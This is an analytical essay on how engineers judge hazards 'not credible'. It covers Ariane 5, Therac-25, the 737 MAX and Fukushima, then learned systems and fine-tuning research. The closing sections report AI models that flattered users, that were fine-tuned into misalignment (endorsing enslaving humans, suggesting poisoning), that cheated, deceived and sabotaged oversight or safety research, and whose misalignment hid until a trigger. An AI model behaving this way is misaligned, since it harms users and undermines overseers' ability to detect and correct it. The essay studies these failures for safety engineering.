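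The source code did not explain why three variables were left unprotected. The board writes that, with so much project paperwork, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from external review. The unit's specification listed no limits on its use, so nobody had a stated limit to compare with the new trajectory.

#### Whether the judgement was ever sound

The judgment that the variable would stay within its limit was correct for Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the older rocket's trajectory kept it there with an adequate margin, but also that nobody had analysed or fully understood what values the variable could take after lift-off when engineers decided to leave it unprotected. Because nobody had properly shown why the judgment held, they may not have noticed that it did not carry over to Ariane 5. Engineers justifying it in writing would have had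 to mention the trajectory.

Hindsight makes the error look more obvious than it was. The board says that the reviews dealt successfully with thousands of problems and that errors of this type are hard to detect. The engineers had also looked at the hazard, which is more than many teams do. Their decision about the trajectory is harder to defend, because they had that information and agreed not to use it. Suppose the turntable test had cost $1 million and was certain to find the fault. With $370 million at stake, it was worth running if the chance of such a fault was above one in 370, and few engineers would have put the chance lower than that for a rocket that had never flown.

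#### The recommendations

The full list is in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, and several of its fourteen points concern assumptions:

- Put trajectory data into specifications and test requirements.
- Give the documents that justify design decisions the same attention as the code, and keep the two consistent.
- Identify every implicit assumption that the code and its justification documents make about values supplied by the equipment, and check these against the restrictions on the equipment's use.
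- Bring in reviewers from outside the project, and have reviews consider the substance of arguments instead of checking that somebody has done a verification.
- Switch off the alignment function at lift-off, and run no software in flight unless the flight needs it.

The last of these would have prevented the accident even if nobody had noticed the overflow. ESA promised in *Ariane 501* (1996) to act on all the recommendations, including by simulating real trajectories on the inertial reference system's electronics.

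The board attributed the failure to errors in specifying and designing the software. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought it had blamed the wrong people. He argued that the software did exactly what its specification asked, and that the same conversion built in hardware would have failed in the same way. The range of the horizontal bias follows from the physics of the launcher, and a programmer is in no position to know it, so Le Lann placed the fault with whoever should have established what the new rocket required. The disagreement is partly about professional labels, since both accounts trace the failure to the missing trajectory. But it affects where to look for such errors, because a careful review of the program alone would not have found this one.

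### Removal of another protection: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), that could treat patients with an electron beam or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

AECL set aside the hazard that a software error would make the machine deliver the wrong dose. In March 1983 the company analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner report that AECL justified neither number.

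AECL's stated assumptions help explain the tiny probabilities. AECL said that extensive testing, on a simulator and in the field, had reduced programming errors, and that the analysis excluded any that remained. It also said that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as alpha particles. The probabilities therefore seem to describe only how often the hardware would make the computer go wrong, but someone who read only the diagram could easily take them for the reliability of the whole system.

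Testing could not have supported such figures anyway. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failures occurred in those hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 900 hours.

#### What the interlocks had been doing

The Therac-25's two predecessors, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, were older machines to which AECL and a French partner had added a computer for convenience. They kept their hardware interlocks, which stop the beam if something is wrong, whatever the software does. The Therac-20 had separate circuits to monitor the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the old software, relied more on software for safety, and decided not to duplicate all the hardware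 protection.

AECL left out of the Therac-25 the hardware interlocks that had made the old software safe to use. After the accidents, investigators found related faults in the Therac-20's software, which had injured nobody because that machine's interlocks worked. The Therac-20's clean record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, and it put no useful bound on how often the software alone would fail dangerously.

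The computerised machine was on sale by late 1982, a few months before AECL drew the fault tree, so the safety analysis can hardly have guided the decision to drop the interlocks.

#### How the judgement survived contrary evidence

The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient said the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers told him it could not.

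In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL attributed the overdose to a faulty microswitch, changed the design, and told users that the machine was safer. In November the Canadian radiation authority asked for software changes and additional hardware interlocks. In December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns after treatment. Leveson and Turner note that the machine used to treat her already had the design change made after the Hamilton overdose.

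AECL wrote to the Yakima hospital in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. By then AECL knew about the Hamilton incident, and the patient in Georgia had sued the company. It gave much the same answer after an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March and suggested an electrical fault at the hospital. The Tyler machine went back into service on 7 April and overdosed another patient four days later. No one found a software problem until after that overdose. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in May, but it stayed in use, and another Yakima patient received an overdose in January 1987.

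Any of the early reports might have led the company to the error if it had tested its claim that the hazard was impossible. A log of how often the Therac-20's interlocks had activated might also have revealed the error, if anyone had kept one.

According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL assumed in its later analysis that software would fail once in 10,000 hours. If its 1983 figures were also hourly rates, this was ten million times the probability it had given for selecting the wrong energy. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* criticises the new figure too, because using a single rate for every kind of software error is like using a single rate for every fault a car can have. But AECL no longer relied on the failure rate alone. A consultant inspected the code and could not establish high confidence in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy selection, so AECL fitted interlocks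 independent of the computer.

#### Whether the judgement was ever sound

It was reasonable to think that software faults would not hurt Therac-20 patients, but only because the machine had interlocks. The same judgement was unsound from the start for the Therac-25, because AECL's analysis excluded the hazard by assumption. This was visible at the time, since the exclusion was the first assumption in AECL's own report.

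However, Leveson and Turner say the mistakes were fairly common in the industry, that other companies were also coming to think hardware interlocks were not worth the expense, and that naming a single cause for an accident is usually a serious mistake. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. One programmer wrote it over several years, with very little documentation.

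The Therac-25 accidents are also unusual because coding errors contributed to them. Leveson and Turner write that in most accidents involving computers, the mistake is in the requirements, which omit something or mishandle conditions in the environment. The Ariane 5 failure, three years after their paper, fit that description.

### Growth of the design: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions, the engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

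The hazard was that MCAS would do this when it should not. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, explains that Boeing considered MCAS running to its full extent without cause and rated this "major". That is the second-lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and implies a heavier workload for the crew or a reduced ability to control the aircraft. Boeing judged it not credible that the fault would bring down an aircraft in normal flight.

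Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and would correct it at once. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric trim.

Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator. The test reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause, but not the fault behind it, because the test was about the response to MCAS whatever the cause. In practice, a likely cause was a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which also sets off other warnings. The control column shakes to warn of a stall, and the crew sees messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing never tested how pilots would respond to the tail movement and these warnings together.

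The rating also affected the design. Aviation rules require much more protection against catastrophic failures than against less severe ones, and the original MCAS could act on a single sensor's reading. A higher rating would probably have made relying on one sensor very hard to defend.

#### What changed

Boeing designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and extended it to lower ones during development. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* describes this as a move from an extreme situation into normal flight. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator after a change in March 2016, and Boeing kept the same rating. The new evaluation used the same assumption about pilots as the earlier one.

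The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was poorly informed about MCAS's larger role. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing mentioned the software to the agency in 2012 and 2013 but emphasized the engines and other differences. DeFazio and Larsen, two members of Congress, cite a company document containing a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as merely an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. MCAS did extend that system, but the description made it sound too familiar to need fresh scrutiny. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and The Columbian reports that the safety assessment the agency received omitted key assumptions about how pilots would react. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audited the FAA, concluded that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first accident,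 even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

#### The outcome

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One of its sensors was wrongly reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes, and the crew countered every push until the last few. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX with another false sensor reading crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people.

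A third crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same sensor fault the day before it crashed. They also went through several rounds of nose-down movement before they worked out what was happening, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing could have run the obvious test of the premise in its simulator, a session with a false sensor reading and all its warnings. The first crash was another chance, but the emergency directive the FAA issued nine days later still relied on pilots, expanding the procedure in the aircraft's flight manual. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that cut off the trim and apparently used them, but the aircraft was by then badly out of trim. The later redesign depended less on a quick human response. Shepardson (2019) reported that MCAS would compare both sensors,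 stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and normally act only once.

#### Whether the judgement was ever sound

The premise may have been acceptable for the narrower version of MCAS that Boeing first designed, because a system that acts only in rare conditions has fewer chances to do harm. But the later expansion of MCAS does not fully explain the error, since a false sensor reading would have caused the same confusing warnings with the earlier version.

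In Boeing's defence, it made the same assumption about pilots for all its models, and the assumption agreed with FAA guidance. The same guidance supported it for other aircraft that have flown for decades. But a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that the available ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory", and the NTSB found in 2019 that certification still did not require better methods.

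### New evidence: Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami then flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level, four metres above the ground around the main buildings. It destroyed emergency generators, cooling pumps and wiring. Three reactor cores overheated and were damaged, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

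The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had dismissed the possibility of a tsunami this high. By TEPCO's own account, it had used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to set the tsunami height the plant must withstand at 5.4 to 6.1 metres. The premise was that no larger wave would come. A second, supporting premise was that the plant would never lose all electrical power for more than a short time. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* identifies the widespread belief in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable" as a major factor. Nobody had planned for several reactors at one site to be in trouble at once.

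The plant had neither a defence against higher waves nor an adequate plan for a long loss of power. According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the regulator told operators that they need not consider a total loss of power, because it was improbable and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report explaining why they need not consider it.

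#### The evidence that arrived

The premise could fail without any change at the plant. Engineers began building in 1967 using the seismology of the time, when people thought the area had little seismic activity. Later evidence undermined this belief in several steps.

In 2002 a government research body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that from 2006 both TEPCO and the regulator knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power, and that one only somewhat higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage a core. Greenpeace International, which opposes nuclear power, says in its critical account *Lessons from Fukushima* that a TEPCO team reported in 2007 a 10% chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more within 50 years. That is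 about a one in 475 chance each year, far too high to dismiss as not credible, though a 6-metre wave would not have reached the main buildings.

Between 2007 and 2009, a new calculation that assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima gave a tsunami of around 15 metres. TEPCO and the regulator decided that the question needed more study, and the company took no temporary measures in the meantime. In June 2009 the tsunami researcher Yukinobu Okamura demanded to know why a regulatory panel had ignored evidence of a huge tsunami in the ninth century. TEPCO was still discussing its estimates with the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

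Its earthquake defences had a similar history. After new guidelines in 2006, TEPCO found that the plant needed many reinforcements, but on its own authority postponed the review deadline from June 2009 to January 2016. It had not reinforced the three oldest reactors when the earthquake struck.

#### Probability used in both directions

The National Diet of Japan's commission accuses TEPCO of using probability selectively. The company cited a low calculated probability as a reason to do nothing about tsunamis. It also justified waiting by arguing that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to guide safety decisions. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that no estimate, high or low, could have led to action.

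The commission also found a motive in TEPCO's concern that new rules might interrupt the running of the plant and weaken its position in lawsuits. The company weighed these risks to itself but ignored the risk to the public. The commission called the disaster "manmade" and attributed it to the system of organisations and regulators rather than to any one person's incompetence.

The causes are not entirely settled. The IAEA attributes the accident to the tsunami, but the commission thought TEPCO had been too quick to do so. It thought the earthquake might already have damaged equipment in the oldest reactor, which nobody could inspect because of the radiation. If so, a higher sea wall would not have prevented all the damage.

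#### Whether the judgement was ever sound

The original estimate may have been reasonable given what was known in the 1960s, although the National Diet of Japan's commission considers even the construction guidelines of that period insufficient. The estimate was open to doubt after 2002, and by 2009 TEPCO could no longer reasonably treat it as established.

A defender of the company could reasonably argue against building an enormous sea wall straight away, because 15 metres was the result of one hypothetical calculation, the official method still gave about 6, and every utility receives alarming studies that come to nothing. These reasons are much weaker against cheaper precautions. One air-cooled diesel generator survived and supplied Unit 6, and Units 5 and 6 avoided core damage. The commission thinks the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had told TEPCO about the measures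 that the United States required after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and TEPCO had adopted them.

In the other three cases, a missing test would have exposed the error, or at least might have. TEPCO already had the contrary result, but it had no rule requiring a higher estimate to lead to a decision by a set date, or to temporary protection until someone decided.

### Allowing for hindsight

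These four judgements are well known because they failed. The Ariane engineers left three variables unprotected, and the inquiry traced the loss of the rocket to only one. Decisions that cause no trouble, like the other two, don't prompt inquiries. The cases therefore can't show how often such judgements are wrong, and somebody who read only accident reports would conclude that engineers should never omit a safety check.

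It is fairer to judge these decisions by what people knew at the time and how much effort it would have taken to find out more. TEPCO's is the hardest to defend, because it had the tsunami estimate and cheaper options than a seawall. AECL had reports of injured patients. The Ariane partners had the trajectory and a feasible test, but no warning that anything was wrong. Boeing's decision before the first crash is the most debatable, since it had run a test and followed official guidance. It had much less excuse after the crash.

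Some of the changes were also easier to notice than others. Reusing the Ariane software, omitting the Therac-25's interlocks and extending MCAS were all deliberate decisions, and an organisation can require a review of such decisions. The change in tsunami risk at Fukushima did not come from an engineering decision, so it would not have triggered a review. Similarly, the warehouse robot's developers might recheck their premise about children whenever they altered the robot and still not learn that a nursery had opened next door.

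## Why the judgement is harder for systems that learn from data

A nursery next door would make it more likely that a child gets into the warehouse. Whether the robot would then brake depends on its person detector, which its developers understand less well than the Ariane engineers understood their software. Nobody has fully specified what the detector should do, and nobody can list every image it will receive. Engineers can rarely change one part of a learned system and be sure that the rest behaves as before. Further training can also change how the system handles kinds of input that were not in the new training data. Each of these four properties removes some of the evidence engineers normally use to call a hazard not credible.

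### A specification made of examples

An engineer can often show that hand-written software cannot do something by pointing to the lines of code that prevent it. Nobody can search a person detector the way the Ariane engineers searched their program, because the detector consists of millions of numbers adjusted during training, none of which is a rule about crouching workers.

The developers specified the task only through labelled pictures, and many rules can fit the same pictures. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If nearly every adult in the robot's training pictures wears a high-visibility vest, the detector may have learned to find vests. It would then pass every test on people in vests, and the developers could go on believing it recognised people. Testing it on photographs of staff without vests would expose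 the mistake, but somebody would have to suspect the problem to think of taking them.

Training also favours common cases, because training works by reducing the total error. If one training picture in 1,000 shows somebody lying on the floor, a detector that misses all of those people loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Labelling mistakes add to the problem, because if someone labelling the pictures forgets to draw a box around a worker, the detector learns to ignore people who look like that.

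The judgement that a detector could not credibly overlook a person in plain view assumes that the detector has learned the right rule, and developers can check this only by watching how it behaves. They still have good reason to use learned detectors. Paterson and colleagues point out that machine learning is strongest on problems that conventional programming handles badly, and nobody has written rules by hand that find people in photographs nearly as well.

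### A clean record on the wrong pictures

Suppose the detector finds the person in all of 30,000 test images, every one of which shows an adult. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3 ÷ 30,000, or one in 10,000. Then the site changes, and 1% of the images with a person in them show a child. If the detector misses 20% of those, and misses adults at the rate of the bound, its overall miss rate is:

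(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.20) ≈ 0.0021

That is about 2 in 1,000, roughly twenty times the bound, although the detector works exactly as well on adults as before. If even one image in 2,000 contained a child, the miss rate would double.

The developers would learn more about how well the detector finds children from fifteen pictures of different children than from another million clean images of adults. If the detector missed 20% of children, it would find all fifteen only 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵), so the developers would almost certainly see at least one miss.

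The robot takes many pictures of anyone in its path, so missing a child in one image need not cause an accident. If the misses were independent, the robot would miss a child in ten successive images about once in 10 million. But successive images show the same child in the same coat in front of the same shelf, so a detector that misses the child once will probably miss again. The true rate is somewhere between one in five, the rate for a single image, and one in 10 million, and the developers cannot narrow it down without pictures of children.

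Since developers cannot collect every input, they have to assume that the system behaves smoothly between the examples they have. The National Academies describe this as expecting an input between two training examples to get a response between theirs. This is reasonable for a worker who is halfway between standing and crouching, but less reasonable for a toddler when the training examples are all adults, because a toddler does not fall between any two of them.

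The National Academies also warn that many learned systems work in "open worlds", where new kinds of object turn up even within the conditions the designers planned for. A developer who says no unlisted input could matter is therefore also making a claim about things that may not exist yet.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification can cover more inputs than any test. A proof about a neural network usually has this form:

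for every input x in region R, the output f(x) is in set S

- f is the network.
- R is the range of inputs that the proof covers.
- S is the set of outputs that the engineers consider acceptable.

For example, a tiny network might compute 2x − y from two inputs, x and y, and mark a person if the result is above zero. If R contains every case in which x is between 0.5 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible result in R is (2 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.7, so the network marks a person throughout the region. The proof does not cover cases outside R. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.3, the result is −0.1, so the network misses the person.

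Verification programs do something similar for a real network, one layer at a time. Their estimates of the possible outputs tend to get looser with each layer. When an estimate becomes too loose to prove anything, the program splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, which is one reason these methods are hard to use on large networks.

Formal proofs work best when a network has few inputs and each one has a clear meaning. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of a set of small networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so an engineer could define "an aircraft close ahead" by setting limits on five numbers.

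Nobody can define "every image that shows a child" by setting limits on the six million numbers that make up an image. Verifiers of image networks usually start from one photograph and let each value in it change slightly. If each value in a photograph of a crouching worker may move up or down by two brightness levels, it has up to five possible settings, and the number of possible images has more than four million digits. A proof would cover all of these images, but they would look the same to a person.

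A proof can also establish the wrong property. Many proofs show only that a network's answer stays the same throughout the region. If the detector misses the worker in the original photograph, such a proof shows that it also misses the worker in every slightly altered copy. If the robot's route planner ignores some of the people that the detector marks, even a perfect proof about the detector does not remove the hazard.

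Proofs can still justify skipping some tests. If the developers have proved that sensor noise below a certain level cannot change a correct answer on a set of photographs, they need not test those photographs with noise below that level, but the proof doesn't support any claim about how the system handles children.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If developers cannot list the unusual inputs, they can try to make the system detect them. An out-of-distribution detector compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The robot can then slow down or stop. The National Academies consider such detection essential in open worlds. They also want systems to act cautiously when uncertain. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can.

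The benefit could be large. If the alarm catches 90% of the images in which the person detector misses a child, the miss rate for children falls from 20% to 2%, and the overall rate from about 2 in 1,000 to about 3 in 10,000. But if the alarm also goes off for 1% of ordinary images, a camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and the warehouse staff would soon want to switch the alarm off.

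The 90% figure is also hard to justify, because the developers cannot measure it without the pictures of children they decided not to collect. They could test the alarm on other unfamiliar objects, but an alarm that responds to a wheelbarrow may not respond to a child.

The National Academies explain that these alarms are never perfect because networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that training required. If body size hardly varied in the training pictures, the network may barely represent it, and the alarm may not distinguish a nearby child from an adult further away. The alarm and the person detector can then fail on the same child for the same reason, just as two safety arguments can both fail when they rely on the same bad measurement.

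Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that common methods measure either a network's uncertainty or an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation, and that neither shows whether the input is of a new kind. For example, a network can be confident about a kind of object that was absent from its training data, and uncertain about a blurred picture of a familiar one.

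### Pedestrians, school buses and motorways

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing.

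The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The investigators did not establish that anybody had considered this hazard and judged it not credible, and the designers may not have thought it through. The hazard was not remote, because most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen away from junctions. When Uber later ran revised software on the recorded sensor data, the company reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

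The Uber accident had causes besides the software's shortcomings. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. A test with an actor and a bicycle would have required very little money and effort compared with the harm the accident caused.

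Putting a situation on the list does not guarantee that a system will handle it. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, filed a software recall with the federal road safety regulator because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, a situation familiar to American learner drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo updated the software to prevent them. Developers of a learned system have to measure whether a repair has worked, because they cannot tell from the code.

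Waymo's record also contains some of the best evidence that leaving out a whole set of conditions can work. Its public service avoided motorways until November 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found that up to January 2025 its driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas.

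That result shows that a company could run a large service safely without first proving that its cars could cope with every kind of road. Waymo gathered the missing evidence about motorways when the exclusion was about to end, by trying rides there with its own employees before admitting the public. The result does not show how much of the improvement came from the exclusion, because the comparison also left out human crashes on motorways.

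The exclusion was credible partly because the cars planned their routes on a map and tracked their own position, so they did not need to recognise a motorway by sight. The National Academies discuss a car that, by contrast, uses computer vision to check for fog, because it is allowed to drive only in daylight and good weather. If the vision system makes mistakes, the car will sometimes drive in conditions that its developers ruled out.

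For the warehouse, the equivalent of a map would be a turnstile that admits one badge holder at a time and cuts power to the robots if anyone climbs over it. Compared with a rule that gate staff enforce, the turnstile would give much stronger support to the claim that no child reaches the floor, and it would work regardless of what the detector has learned.

### Changes that spread through the system

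In a well-designed conventional program, engineers can often replace one part and show that the others don't depend on it. A neural network uses many of the same numbers for everything it does. If the warehouse developers retrain the detector on 5,000 pictures of forklifts, they may change how well it finds crouching workers. The clean record on 30,000 images comes from the detector before retraining, so it may not hold for the new version.

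*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". This is an overstatement, since most changes have small effects elsewhere, but developers can rarely tell in advance which changes will have large ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in detail. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

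OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training adjustments separately and then combining them into one model. This update included changes that made better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

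OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required before release tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, but their work had not become part of the release process.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on that evidence alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

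Sycophancy was a known hazard that OpenAI had no test for, and the account does not show that anyone there had judged it not credible. However, the company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and it later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. A developer who skips a check because a change looks minor also assumes that its effects will be minor. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when nobody can measure them exactly.

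The company's managers had a harder task than its critics have. A company that stopped every release because one tester felt uneasy might never release anything. User trials are generally a sensible source of evidence, but they were a poor one for this hazard because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate it highly.

### Training that changes more than intended

Developers often adapt a finished language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on a small set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model to write code in its own style and see no reason to check how it answers questions about marriage, on the assumption that training on code affects only how the model writes code.

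In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, found that this premise can fail badly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the aims and values its developers intended.

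#### The controls and the survey

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes several comparisons the researchers used to find out what had caused the change. When they trained the model on the same requests with secure code as the answers, the misalignment disappeared, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a computer security class. The misalignment therefore seemed to come from examples that deceived a user who did not know about the flaw.

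Evans thinks that training changes the character that the model plays. An assistant who is malicious about code but kind about everything else would be strange, and the training data contains fewer characters like that than generally malicious ones. He adds that nobody has a full explanation.

Before publishing, the team ran a small survey asking people to predict the result without knowing that it was surprising. The respondents did not expect it, and Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted it. If a developer had asked them whether the hazard was credible, they would probably have said no. The survey was informal, so we can't infer much from it about how often experts get such questions wrong, but it shows that in this case their agreement that the hazard wasn't credible would have been weak evidence.

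A small check would probably have caught the problem. If the model misbehaves in 5.9% of its answers, a sample of 50 answers to varied questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. The choice of questions matters more than the number. The model refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe, so a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests might have found nothing wrong.

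#### How general the effect is

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so the more harmful examples are also harder to spot by eye. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect.

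Realistic training gave milder results. When Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Evans reports that Anthropic, another AI company, found broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat in a setup close to the company's normal coding training. When the company let the model help with safety research, the model tried to sabotage the work.

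The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families tested. Those four included GPT-4o and one of the two open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found the effect, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

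Evans says that insecure code often does not affect weaker models, but that other kinds of narrow bad data do. A developer who tested only with insecure code could wrongly conclude that a small model was immune.

#### Doubts about the measurements

The widely quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original team chose because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was about 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

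The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on the scoring, which another language model usually does. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52% of the time after training on crude toilet themes.

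These figures weaken the theory that a model's behaviour deteriorates only after it learns something malicious. They do not support skipping the check, because they suggest that harmless data can have a similar effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some.

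*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and reports that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one of them. A developer who sees an average of 1% might miss a sharp rise in deception.

#### Repairs that may not hold

Several remedies look promising. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. Stopping early prevented the misalignment in every affected run and kept 93% of the task performance on average, though only 75% in one run. But when Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule for a model trained on risky financial advice, they found no version that learned the task as well while staying much better aligned.

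Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again.

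Mixing harmless conversations into the training data can also hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned in ordinary tests after such mixed training. Adding an instruction about coding to the start of the conversation brought the misaligned answers back, and they became more common as the share of insecure code in the training data rose. For such a model, the 50 varied questions would reveal no misalignment and lead testers to the wrong conclusion. The test has to match the context in which the model will be used, including any instructions that precede the user's question.

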